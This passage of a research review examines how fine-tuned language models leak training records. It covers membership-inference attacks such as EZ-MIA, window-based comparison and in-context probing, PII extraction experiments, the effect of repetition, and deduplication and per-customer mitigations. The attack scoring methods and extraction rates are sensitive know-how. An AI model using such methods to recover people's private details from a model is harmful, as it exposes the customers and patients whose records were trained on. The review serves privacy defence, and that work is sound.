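Some researchers think this line of work gets too much attention. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with memorization of training data or with cryptographic protection of users' chats. They argue that research has fixated on models repeating pretraining text, which is often public. They consider other harms more pressing, such as AI agents passing on private data while doing a task, or models working out where someone lives from a photo.

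This argument is reasonable for web pages, since an attacker gains little by extracting something already online. It is much weaker for support tickets and hospital letters, which were never public. It is also an argument about priorities, so it isn't evidence of which stage of training leaks more.

### Three attacks on fine-tuned models

Two of the best recent attacks on fine-tuned models use the base model as their reference model.

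Ilić and colleagues' attack, EZ-MIA, looks only at tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, as the previous section mentioned. For each of these, the attacker calculates how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token, and then computes

> score = sum of all increases ÷ sum of all decreases

Suppose a ticket has three such tokens, with changes of +1.2, +0.6 and −0.3. The score is 1.8 ÷ 0.3 = 6, which suggests that the ticket was in the training data. Changes of +0.5, −0.6 and −0.4 would give a score of only 0.5.

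The attack ignores correctly predicted tokens because of the 1 − p rule. If the model already predicts a token confidently, training on it changes little, so members and non-members look alike on that token. Ilić and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 by counting how often fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking. Among wrongly predicted tokens, the correct token moved up 69.1% of the time in members and 51.8% in non-members. Among correctly predicted tokens, the figures were 32.1% and 27.8%.

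Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, examined why comparing average losses works poorly. After they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on educational texts, its loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token on members and 0.331 on non-members. The biggest drops came on terms used throughout the dataset, which the model had learned to predict in members and non-members alike. These drops are almost no help in telling the two apart, but they can dominate an average.

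Their attack, Window-Based Comparison, therefore counts how often the loss fell and ignores by how much. It slides a window along the text and checks whether the fine-tuned model's total loss inside the window is lower than the base model's. The score is the share of windows where it is lower, averaged over window lengths from 2 to 40 tokens, and a higher score indicates membership.

For example, suppose two texts have ten tokens each. In the first, the loss falls by 5 on a single technical term in the middle and rises by 0.1 on each of the other nine tokens. In the second, it falls by 0.2 on every token. The average drop is 0.41 in the first text and 0.2 in the second, so an attack based on averages would pick the first as more likely to be a member. With windows of three tokens, only three of the eight windows in the first text count as evidence of membership, compared with all eight in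 the second.

In-context probing doesn't need the base model. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, start from the idea that a model has little left to learn from a record it has already trained on. To test this, they took a model fine-tuned on medical questions and answers and trained it slightly further on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The loss fell by an average of 0.125 on the members and 0.368 on the non-members.

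An outsider can't train the company's model, but may be able to imitate a training step with a prompt. The attacker puts related text before the record, such as a similar record or a copy with some words masked, and measures how much this raises the record's probability. A small rise suggests that the model had already learned the record. The prompt only roughly imitates training. When Lu and colleagues used similar records as prompts, the prompt's effect had a correlation of 0.547 with the effect of a real training step.

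The table gives a selection of results, with Lu and colleagues' figures coming from the version that uses altered copies of the record.

| Attack | Fine-tuned model | Data | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-MIA | GPT-2 (124M) | XSum (news) | 0.993 | 82.6% |
| EZ-MIA | GPT-2 (124M) | WikiText (encyclopedia) | 0.984 | 66.3% |
| EZ-MIA | Llama 2 7B | AG News | 0.961 | 46.7% |
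| EZ-MIA | Llama 2 7B | WikiText | 0.771 | 9.4% |
| Window-based | Pythia 2.8B | Khan Academy (synthetic lessons) | 0.837 | 14.6% |
| Window-based | Pythia 2.8B | Stanford (synthetic lessons) | 0.854 | 19.4% |
| In-context probing | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | HealthcareMagic (medical) | 0.942 | 17.2% |
| In-context probing | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | CNN-DM (news) | 0.965 | 51.8% |
| In-context probing | Pythia 2.8B | HealthcareMagic (medical) | 0.853 | 12.2% |

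Every AUC here is higher than the best in the LiRA study's standard pretraining runs. Differences in the texts themselves probably don't explain the gap, at least for the last two attacks, because Chen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both ran a word-counting classifier like Maricato's, and it scored close to 0.5.

The share of members found varies far more than the AUC. On HealthcareMagic, the closest of these datasets to customer records, an attack with an AUC of 0.942 found only 17.2% of members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA found 33.1% of the XSum members on GPT-2, while the window-based attack found 2.6% on Khan Academy. Some of the difference between the GPT-2 and Llama 2 rows comes from the training method, since Ilić and colleagues used full fine-tuning for GPT-2 and LoRA for Llama 2.

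All three attacks require the full candidate text and the model's probabilities for its tokens, so a customer using the provider's support chat couldn't run them.

### Names that the model never had to write

A company can't tell from a high detection rate whether its model will output a customer's name. Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They studied a situation familiar to many companies, where the personal details were in the documents the model read but never in the answers it learned to give. For example, a model that drafts a follow-up plan from a hospital letter has no need to produce the patient's name.

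They used three datasets, two of them private records from a Munich university hospital:

| Documents | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic financial texts in seven languages | 27,636 for training | Choose the type of document |
| German pathology reports, 2020–2023 | About 2,550 | Fill in five fields about a tumour |
| German discharge summaries, 1996–2014 | 26,306 | Write the follow-up plan, with PII masked |

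Most experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, and the researchers fine-tuned six more models on the discharge summaries. They used QLoRA, which is LoRA applied to a compressed copy of the base model. They planned 10 to 25 passes over the training data, stopping once results on held-out data no longer improved.

To test extraction, they prompted each model with the 50 tokens before a personal detail and checked whether greedy decoding produced it. They focused on names, and counted near matches as correct in the hospital data. In an easier version, the prompt also included the first letter of the name. They ran the same tests on the base models. A base model has presumably never seen these private hospital records, so its correct answers show how often the name can be guessed from context.

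The results for names in the discharge summaries, with the first letter given, were as follows. The number of different names is in brackets.

| Model | Correct name, base model | Correct name, fine-tuned | Any name in the dataset, base model | Any name in the dataset, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) | 9,638 | 11,754 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) | 4,885 | 7,143 |
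| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) | 10,633 | 11,650 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) | 9,112 | 13,920 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) | 2,338 | 5,925 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) | 8,379 | 7,564 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) | 8,934 | 6,292 |

Fine-tuning raised the number of correct names in the four smallest models and lowered it in the other three. Without the first letter, the counts were much lower, and fine-tuning did not consistently raise or lower them. The 1B Llama model produced one correct name both before and after fine-tuning, while Gemma 3 12B's count fell from 51 to 40.

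Even the rise in the small models is uncertain. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B five times with different random seeds. The model produced 91 correct names in the run shown above, but 36, 36, 36 and 29 in the others, compared with 25 before fine-tuning. It produced between 12 and 15 different names after fine-tuning, and 15 before. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made this model repeat a few names more often without exposing more of them. If other models vary as much between runs, many of the changes in the table could be due to chance.

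The last two columns count an output as a success if it matches any name in the dataset, even the wrong person's. Szep and colleagues call this cross-memorization, but it is weak evidence of memorization here. A dataset of 26,306 letters contains a great many German names, so any model that can be made to write German names will match thousands of them. When the fine-tuned 1B model was told to "recover" text from its training data, the count rose from 1,604 with the plain prefix to 46,186. Szep and colleagues take such results as a sign that the plain prefix test underestimates memorization, but the base model reached 45,637 with the same "recover" prompt.

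### Why some leaks fell after fine-tuning

Other kinds of PII show how misleading a raw count can be. With the plain prefix, Llama 3.2 1B produced 775 correct postal codes before fine-tuning on the discharge summaries and 30 afterward. The number of correct dates barely changed, from 1,339 to 1,342. Across all types of PII, the share of details extracted fell from 0.93% to 0.60%.

Szep and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning suppressed the base model's general tendency to fill in plausible postal codes. The masked follow-up plans probably contributed too, because the number of masking placeholders in the model's output rose from 1,788 to 4,507. Training on the letters is unlikely to have reduced what the model memorized about them. A model that writes a placeholder may still have memorized the information that belongs there, and a different prompt might extract it.

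On the synthetic financial texts, the share extracted rose only slightly after fine-tuning, from 10.0% to 11.3%. The number of correct email addresses rose from 2,176 to 2,695 and street addresses from 577 to 990, while company names fell from 3,092 to 2,892. The base model's high score is unsurprising because the dataset contains placeholder values, such as "John Doe", that are easy to guess.

Across three training runs, extraction rates on these texts were also two to four percentage points higher in English and Spanish than in German, Italian and Swedish. The differences were statistically significant, but guessing may explain some of them, since a base model may be better at predicting common names in languages it has seen more often.

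The effect of the task is harder to judge because the three datasets also differed in size, language and how easy their details were to guess. The classification dataset leaked most, followed by the discharge summaries and then the pathology reports, whereas earlier research had found more memorization when models learned to write text than when they learned to classify it. In a separate comparison on the pathology reports, training the model to answer in a fixed format made almost no difference to how much it leaked.

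Longer prefixes generally helped, with a sharp improvement between 25 and 50 tokens and little after that. On the discharge summaries, the fine-tuned model tended to keep improving slowly as the prefix grew, while the base model levelled off between 50 and 100 tokens and sometimes got worse. The fine-tuned model may have memorized some of the letters, in which case more of the original text would be a better cue, or it may simply have become better at reading long German medical letters.

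The study has no equivalent of the model fine-tuned without Marta Quill's ticket, so it can't separate memorization from general learning about hospital letters. The same problem also affects its finding that fine-tuned models gave the correct names higher probabilities than base models did.

### How far the comparison holds

It is fair to conclude that membership inference detects records used in fine-tuning, as companies usually do it, more easily than texts used in pretraining. Part of the gap exists because attacks on fine-tuned models have a better reference model, whereas Duan and colleagues found it hard to choose a good one for pretrained models. This can't explain the whole gap, because the LiRA study gave the attacker excellent reference models and still got weaker results than most of those in the table above.

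The closest comparison between pretraining and fine-tuning uses the raw loss, which needs no reference model, on the deduplicated version of Pythia 2.8B. Duan and colleagues got an AUC of 0.507 for its pretraining data. After two passes of full fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues got 0.701 on HealthcareMagic and about 0.85 on two other datasets. But Chen and colleagues got only 0.55 to 0.59 on six datasets with the standard version of Pythia 2.8B, even after three passes. Results can therefore differ more between two fine-tuning experiments than between fine-tuning and pretraining, so a company shouldn't assume that a published detection rate applies to its own model.

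Published extraction rates don't show that fine-tuning leaks more than pretraining. Maricato extracted contact details from 16.6% of the documents tested on a pretrained model, while Szep and colleagues' fine-tuned 1B model leaked 0.60% of the PII in the discharge summaries. These rates aren't directly comparable. Maricato drew 32 samples per document and included many code files, where the same address may occur in hundreds of places. Szep and colleagues used greedy decoding on a different, smaller model. Fine-tuned models can also leak much more than 0.60%. Noor and colleagues extracted about 19% of their planted secrets, some of which appeared 50 times.

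Few studies keep the record, its number of appearances and the model the same at both stages. An experiment that did so could start with an open model whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public, such as OLMo 2. The researchers would write several thousand fictional support tickets, each with a random phone number, and assign them at random to five groups:

| Group | When the model sees each ticket | Appearances |
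|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early in pretraining | 3 |
| 2 | In the last steps of pretraining | 3 |
| 3 | During fine-tuning | 3 |
| 4 | During fine-tuning, followed by more training on unrelated text | 3 |
| 5 | Never | 0 |

Researchers would test groups 1 and 2 after pretraining and again after fine-tuning, and groups 3 and 4 after their own training. Every test would use the same membership attacks and the same number of extraction attempts. Group 5 would show how often the model guessed a phone number correctly by chance.

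Comparing groups 2 and 3 would come closest to isolating the effect of training stage, since in both the model has only just been trained on the tickets. Fine-tuning usually differs from late pretraining in its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and in how much other text is mixed in with the tickets. The researchers would therefore repeat group 3 with the pretraining learning rate, and then with the same proportion of web text as in late pretraining. Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show how much of the risk comes from training on the tickets last.

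Bordt and Pawelczyk's method would make this comparison less expensive, because they ran ten experiments in one training run and found no measurable interference between them. If the difference between groups 2 and 3 disappeared once the learning rate and the mix of text matched, a company could expect to reduce leakage by changing those settings. If the difference remained, something else about adapting a finished model would have to be responsible, and changing the settings alone would not be enough.

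## How much does repetition matter, and does deduplication help?

The experiment proposed above would show the model each ticket three times, but real customer data repeats far less evenly. A customer with a faulty router may write in ten times, giving the same name and phone number each time. Email programs add a signature to every message and usually quote the earlier messages below a reply, so the first email in a thread of six can appear six times. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, found 24,480 different email addresses in 10,000 Enron emails. Most appeared once or twice, but the most frequent appeared 879 times.

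Each pass over the data, called an epoch, multiplies these counts. With three epochs, a number that occurs in ten tickets gets thirty exposures. Extra epochs increase memorization, as extra copies do, though the two aren't quite equivalent because epochs also repeat the rest of the dataset. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples. They counted an example as memorized if the model, given 12 to 20 tokens of it, reproduced the next 20 exactly. Memorization rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the model reached its best score on the task or on held-out text. A company that trains until accuracy stops improving may therefore end up with a model that has memorized many records.

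### Planted secrets

Noor and colleagues measured how leakage grows with the number of copies. They started with 75,000 ordinary training examples: 20,000 news articles to sort by topic, 20,000 pairs of sentences to compare, and 35,000 passages in which the model had to list all the PII. They then added their 800 secrets, which were email addresses and phone numbers. Of these, 200 appeared once, 150 twice, 150 five times, 120 ten times, 100 twenty times and 80 fifty times. Counting repeats, the secrets made up about 10% of the training data. Each added example gave the model the text before the secret and asked for the secret as the answer.

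The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA for three epochs, then prompted every model with the same text and used greedy decoding. The table shows the share of secrets extracted, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
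| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each column contains different secrets, so the ones with fifty copies might have been easier to learn. To check, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 secrets at five levels of repetition. The model leaked none of them at one copy, 36% at five, 90% at ten, 95% at twenty and 98% at fifty. Repetition caused the increase, at least for this model.

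The differences between models are less reliable. Noor and colleagues also fine-tuned all four models with the settings that gave each one the best results on the three tasks. Gemma 3 1B then leaked 93.6% of the secrets with ten copies, compared with 1.1% in the table, and VaultGemma leaked 95.8%, compared with none. Gemma 3 1B also leaked about 30% of the secrets that appeared only once, although this figure varied widely between runs. Its accuracy at comparing sentences rose from 74.6% to 80.6%. A company can't assume that a model is safe up to some fixed number of copies, because the settings that give the best accuracy may also make the model leak far more.

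VaultGemma's developers pretrained it with differential privacy, but that guarantee covers only the pretraining data, so it doesn't protect records that a company adds later.

### Phone numbers in real emails

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested lower levels of repetition. They fine-tuned two models on Enron emails, including 2,000 that contained a phone number. Of these, 1,000 appeared once, 250 twice, 250 three times, 250 four times and 250 five times. They then prompted the models with the text before each number and used greedy decoding.

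| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

With five copies, Llama 3.2 1B leaked 73.6% of the numbers in Al Sahili and colleagues' experiment but only 16.4% of the secrets in Noor and colleagues' main experiment. Both teams used LoRA at the same size and trained for three epochs, but Al Sahili and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high. They also updated the weights after every 4 examples instead of every 64, so each email made up a larger share of the updates it contributed to. The texts differed too, so the training settings may not explain the whole gap.

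The figures for a single copy probably overstate memorization. Al Sahili and colleagues don't report how many of the numbers the base models could already produce. The Enron emails have been public for years and may have been in the pretraining data. An office number might also occur in several of the other emails. These explanations work less well for the rise from one copy to five, provided the groups were otherwise similar. (The slight drop between three and four copies for Llama is small enough to be chance.)

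### Why frequency predicts less in hospital letters

Szep and colleagues concluded that frequency is a poor predictor of memorization, which seems to contradict both experiments. For each name in their hospital discharge summaries, they compared how often it occurred in the training data with how often the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B produced it. Training frequency explained only 23.7% of the variance in output frequency. On the trend line, the model produced a name one more time for about every 21 additional occurrences.

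This is partly a matter of measurement. Explaining 23.7% of the variance corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.49. The figure also comes from a single training run, and a name counts as extracted even if the model produced it in response to another patient's letter, which is weak evidence of memorization, as explained earlier.

The training data also differed. Every copy of a planted secret followed the same text, which the testers later used as the prompt, so each copy strengthened the link between that exact prompt and the secret. A surname in a hospital letter might follow "Dear Mr" in one place and a ward address in another. Each occurrence strengthens a different link, and a test with one prefix uses only some of them. The planted secrets were also the answers the models learned to give, whereas the names never appeared in the answers. Szep and colleagues found that their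 model memorized details in the letters' headers, which were among the most frequent in the dataset, only when they raised the learning rate about tenfold.

So repetition can have a strong effect when all else is equal but explain little of the variation among real records, which differ in many other ways. Marta Quill's tickets would fall somewhere in between. Her complaint changes each time, but the words just before her number, "Please call back on", may not. Counting how often each customer's details appear is a reasonable way to find people at higher risk, but someone with a low count may still be at risk.

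### How deduplication works

If repetition increases leakage, removing repeated passages should reduce it. Exact deduplication looks for identical passages. The software joins all the training text into one sequence and builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Copies of the same passage end up next to each other, so the software needs to compare only neighbours. If the text at two neighbouring positions matches for at least a set number of tokens, commonly 50, the software deletes one of the copies.

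Near-duplicate removal usually compares whole documents. The software breaks each one into overlapping runs of words and calculates

> similarity = number of runs in both documents ÷ number of runs in either document

Comparing every pair of documents in a large dataset would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each run of words in a document into a number that looks random, and the software records the document's smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short fingerprint. The software then looks for documents whose fingerprints mostly agree and keeps one from each group of near-duplicates. The developers of SlimPajama, a large pretraining dataset, removed documents with a similarity above 0.8 to another document, which cut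 the size of the data by 49.6%.

Neither method does much about a customer who writes in about different problems. Suppose Marta Quill's next ticket reads:

> Ticket 21960. Customer: Marta Quill. The March invoice charged me twice for the same month. Please call back on 617-555-0148.

Ticket 20417, about her router, contains 20 three-word runs, and this one contains 18. They share four: "Customer Marta Quill" and the three runs in "Please call back on 617-555-0148". The similarity is 4 ÷ 34, or about 0.12, far below the 0.8 threshold. The longest passage they share is under 20 tokens, even if every digit is a separate token, so exact deduplication at 50 tokens doesn't remove it either. If her other eight tickets are equally varied, all ten copies of her number remain after deduplication.

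The company could lower the threshold to 15 tokens, but the software would then also delete greetings, product names and standard instructions from tickets throughout the dataset. Deduplication is more useful when an export contains the same ticket twice, or when a reply quotes a long message without changing it.

### What deduplication did for pretrained models

The case for deduplication comes mainly from studies of pretraining, where repetition also makes leaks more likely. *Hubble* (2025) describes models pretrained on text that included planted biographies, each repeated a controlled number of times. An attack on the email addresses in the most repeated biographies succeeded 86% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter model.

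In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated web text produced about a tenth as much memorized text. Xiong and colleagues describe a 2022 follow-up by Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, which found that memorization increased more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that models rarely memorized text with few duplicates.

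These results don't transfer easily to customer records. Most of the memorized passages that Lee and colleagues' original model produced came from advertisements, which a web crawl may contain hundreds of times. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) used the with-and-without comparison, which is better suited to individual customers, and found that deduplication had little effect on the examples with the highest counterfactual memorization. This makes sense, because text with many copies scores low on this measure anyway, and deduplication doesn't remove text that appears only once.

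*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained and found that deduplication reduced memorization of passages repeated up to about 100 times, but not of those repeated more often, probably because the software had missed some near-copies. In the Pythia models, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that deduplication reduced memorization only slightly, possibly because the deduplicated models made 1.5 passes over their data. Maricato's extraction test of Pythia, described earlier, found no reduction.

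### Near-copies that survive

*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) measured how much these missed near-copies matter by planting 100-token passages in a collection of books and fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it for one epoch. Membership inference had an AUC of 0.59 for passages that appeared once and 0.90 for those with ten exact copies. When one copy was left exact and four tokens were changed in each of the other nine, the AUC was still 0.87. Even with 32 tokens changed in each, it was 0.68.

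In their later study, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) calculated how many exact copies would have the same effect on membership inference as one near-copy. Across four models, a near-copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy, so nine such near-copies would add about as much as five or six exact ones. With half the tokens replaced, the figure was still 0.13 to 0.19. In a further test, near-copies increased the risk of approximate extraction in a similar way.

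Exact deduplication can miss repeated text in quoted email threads, because many email programs put a ">" at the start of each quoted line, which breaks up any match of 50 tokens. Shilov and colleagues tested a similar change, inserting one random token after every 20 tokens of a passage. The altered copy counted 0.83 times as much toward memorization as an exact one, yet exact deduplication at 50 tokens would have missed it. A company can avoid this particular problem by stripping the ">" marks and joining broken lines before it looks for duplicates.

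Near-copies are also common in data that developers have already cleaned. Shilov and colleagues took passages that occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama and found, on average, about 4,000 more near-copies of each within 14 edits. Removing exact matches of 50 tokens would still have left about 2,500 versions within 20 edits.

These figures describe whole passages, but a company is more concerned with the few tokens that identify someone. If a hundred customers fill in the same complaint form, their tickets are near-copies, but each contains a different phone number. The model learns the form from these repeats rather than any one number. The risk is greater when one customer submits the same form every month, because the phone number repeats too and only the date and ticket number change.

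It is less clear whether a reworded record still counts as a repeat. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, a paraphrase counted for only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and most of that effect came from words it shared with the original. But their models were small. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found that as models become more capable, pretraining documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates. If this also holds for fine-tuning, a customer who describes the same illness in ten different ways may be at greater risk from a large model than Shilov and colleagues' results suggest.

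### Limiting copies per customer

Unlike the developers of a web dataset, a company usually knows which customer each record belongs to, so it can group the records by customer and keep, for example, at most three for each. This works no matter how differently the records are worded, and it limits how often any detail about a customer is repeated, including details that no software would recognise as PII.

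The amount of useful data lost to a per-customer limit depends on how unevenly tickets are spread across customers. Suppose the internet provider has 10,000 tickets from 5,000 customers, of whom 4,500 wrote once and 500 wrote eleven times. A limit of three tickets per customer would keep 6,000 tickets. All 4,000 discarded tickets would come from the 500 customers with the most trouble, whose problems may be the ones the model most needs to learn about.

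Choosing the limit is also hard. In Noor and colleagues' main experiment, reducing a secret from twenty copies to five would have lowered the extraction rate for Llama 3.2 1B from about 95% to 16%. In Al Sahili and colleagues' experiment, five copies would still have been far too many. So the company would need to plant canaries at several levels of repetition and test them with its own training settings. Many public datasets are little help because they don't show which records belong to the same person, a limitation Szep and colleagues acknowledge in their data.

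An alternative is to limit how often each identifier appears, instead of how often each customer does. Joshi and Smith tried two versions of this on their 10,000 Enron emails. In the first, which they call deduplication, they deleted email headers that contained repeated addresses but kept the messages. In the second, they kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced every later one with a realistic fake, so a later kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL for three epochs on each version.

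| Training data | Share of addresses extracted | Perplexity on held-out Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.308% | 6.43 |
| Headers with repeated addresses deleted | 0.084% | 7.96 |
| Later occurrences replaced with fakes | 0.049% | 6.80 |

Perplexity is a measure of prediction error calculated from the average loss, and lower is better. Replacing the addresses raised it by 5.7%, while deleting headers raised it by 24%. Some of the larger increase is probably due to the test, because the held-out emails still had headers and the model trained on emails with deleted headers had seen fewer of them. On encyclopedia text, that model had a lower perplexity than the one trained on unchanged emails. Joshi and Smith didn't measure accuracy on a task such as answering or sorting emails, so the effect on a company's use of the model is unknown.

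The extraction rates in the table, which correspond to about 75, 21 and 12 addresses, are low partly because the attack was weak. The researchers prompted the models with 16,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which resembles an accidental leak more than an attack by an employee who knows how a particular email begins. A prompt taken from the one email that still contained the real address might have extracted more.

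For Marta Quill's ten varied tickets, the methods would leave the following:

| Method | Copies of her number | Exposures over three epochs | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or near-duplicate removal | 10 | 30 | Nothing |
| At most three tickets per customer | 3 | 9 | Seven tickets |
| One real copy of each number, the rest replaced | 1 | 3 | The correct number in nine tickets |

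In the last row, nine of her ten tickets would contain a fake number. This would do very little harm to a support model, which doesn't need to learn anyone's phone number. The company would also have to replace her name, email address and account number, and the description of her household's evenings would still appear in every ticket that mentions it. A limit on tickets covers those details too, so the two methods work better together. Neither method removes the last real copy, and Gemma 3 1B leaked about 30% of single-copy secrets under the settings that gave it the best accuracy.

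## What can an outsider recover from a fine-tuned model?

Most of the extraction tests described so far gave the attacker the text just before the secret, which few outsiders would have. When Szep and colleagues replaced that text with general-purpose templates and examples, they extracted around 1% of the personal details in their synthetic financial texts, down from 11.3%.

### Queries from someone who knows nothing about the records

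*Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (Sun, Zemour and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attack on a commercial fine-tuning service. The researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune Curie, a version of GPT-3, on Enron emails. Their attacker had almost no prior knowledge and could only send prompts and read the replies.

The first model sorted emails into seven folders. The researchers got it to write free text instead of a folder name, and sent it 1,800 prompts that were either blank or random snippets from the web. They discarded every detail that the base model also produced in the same number of queries. The remaining details included 256 from the training emails, or 4.06% of those in the dataset. Of these, 92 were names of organisations, such as KPMG and C-SPAN, and only 51 were names of people. Precision was 2.45%, so only about one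 in 40 of the remaining details came from the emails, and an attacker without a copy of them would have had to work out which.

The second model was trained on 149 emails to write the body of an email from its subject line. Given the subject lines of those emails, it produced 236 of the personal details in them (27.8%) over 745 queries. Given 255 subject lines it had never seen, it produced 223 of those details (26.3%) over 1,275 queries. Sun and colleagues conclude that someone using such a tool for ordinary work could easily come across other people's details.

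That is plausible, but the two rates are so close that the model might write many of these details into any Enron-like email. The researchers didn't subtract the base model's output this time, and GPT-3 may have seen the Enron emails in pretraining. Precision was 5.7% for one set of subject lines and 13.2% for the other (the paper's text and table differ on which is which), so most of the details in the output matched nothing in the training emails.

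Low precision matters because an outsider can't compare the output with the training data. A model prompted for an address will nearly always write something that looks like one, whether or not it exists. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar attack on pretraining data. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, produced 374 real Enron addresses in response to 5,000 prompts that didn't name anyone. The researchers could count them only because they had the emails.

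### Starting from a name

An attacker looking for a particular person's details knows at least the person's name. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) measured what else such an attacker could learn, and how much it helped to start with more information.

Two datasets were built from real medical and legal questions on Reddit. A language model extended each question and answer into a longer conversation, in which an invented user asked for help with a task such as writing to their doctor or finding a nearby law firm. Each invented user had a consistent profile, including a name, date of birth, email address and city, and appeared in an average of about 2.7 conversations in the medical dataset or 2.5 in the legal one. Because these people were invented, the base model could not have memorized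 their details before fine-tuning, which avoids the main problem with the Enron emails. The assistant's replies contained the details, so the model trained on them directly.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5 7B and used the version saved after five passes, when its loss on held-out data was lowest. The attacker could query this model and see token probabilities, but had neither its weights nor the base model.

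Ordinary decoding can miss a memorized answer because its first token looks unlikely. The researchers' method, COVA, therefore keeps many partial answers until they are complete, and returns a ranked list of guesses. For cities and dates of birth, it also corrects for answers that are likely for anyone:

> score = log-probability of the answer given what the attacker knows about the person − log-probability given only the type of detail

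A small town that becomes likely only after a particular name gets a high score, while Houston gets a low score if the model assigns it a high probability for everyone.

The table shows how often the correct answer was among 50 guesses for the medical model. The attacker knew the person's name in every row.

| What else the attacker knew | City, base model | City, fine-tuned | Email, fine-tuned | Date of birth, fine-tuned |
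|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text before the detail, with other PII removed | 8.0% | 22.6% | 20.8% | 2.6% |
| The subject area and format of the replies | 7.6% | 22.3% | 21.1% | 0.2% |
| A short summary of the person's symptoms | 12.1% | 20.0% | 20.7% | 0.4% |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.2% | 19.8% | 21.0% | 0.4% |
| Background such as age, gender and race | 12.4% | 20.9% | 21.1% | 1.5% |
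| Nothing | 11.1% | 15.7% | 15.9% | 0.2% |

The second row is the most worrying for a company. An attacker who knew only the usual format of the chatbot's replies recovered cities and email addresses about as well as one who had most of the original reply. Anyone with an account could learn that format by using the chatbot.

Fifty guesses is generous, though. With five guesses and only the name, the attacker found 4.6% of email addresses and 2.5% of cities, compared with 2.5% and 0.4% for the base model. Extra guesses help with email addresses, since the attacker could write to all 50, but a list of 50 possible cities tells them very little.

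Dates of birth were much safer. An attacker with only a name found the correct date 0.2% of the time, about the same as 50 random guesses would if patients' birth dates are spread over about 60 years. Having the text that preceded the date raised the success rate about thirteenfold, and having background information instead raised it to 1.5%. But someone who knew a patient's exact age could do better without the model, because 50 random dates from the right year would include the correct one about 14% of the time.

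The legal model's scores need to be compared with the base model's. Given only a name, the attacker found the right city in 36.0% of cases with the legal model, but the rate was already 30.4% with the base model because more of the people in that dataset lived in the same few cities. Fine-tuning raised the rate for email addresses from 6.1% to 14.9%. The rate for dates of birth stayed below 2%.

Furukawa and Oprea treat the improvement over the base model as memorization. This overstates memorization, because fine-tuning also teaches the model which cities and styles of email address are common in the dataset, which improves its guesses about people outside the dataset too. COVA's correction removes some of this effect for cities, but the researchers didn't use it for email addresses. Running the same attack on invented people left out of training would have shown how much of the improvement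 was specific to the people in the records.

Model size also had a large effect. When the attacker had a summary of the symptoms and five guesses, fine-tuning lowered the success rate for email addresses by 0.6 percentage points on a 3-billion-parameter model, but raised it by 4.8 points on the 7-billion one and 13.8 points on a 14-billion one. Tests on small models may therefore understate the risk from the larger ones that many companies use. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model leaked much less than Qwen or Llama models of similar size, so size isn't the only factor.

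### A small medical chatbot

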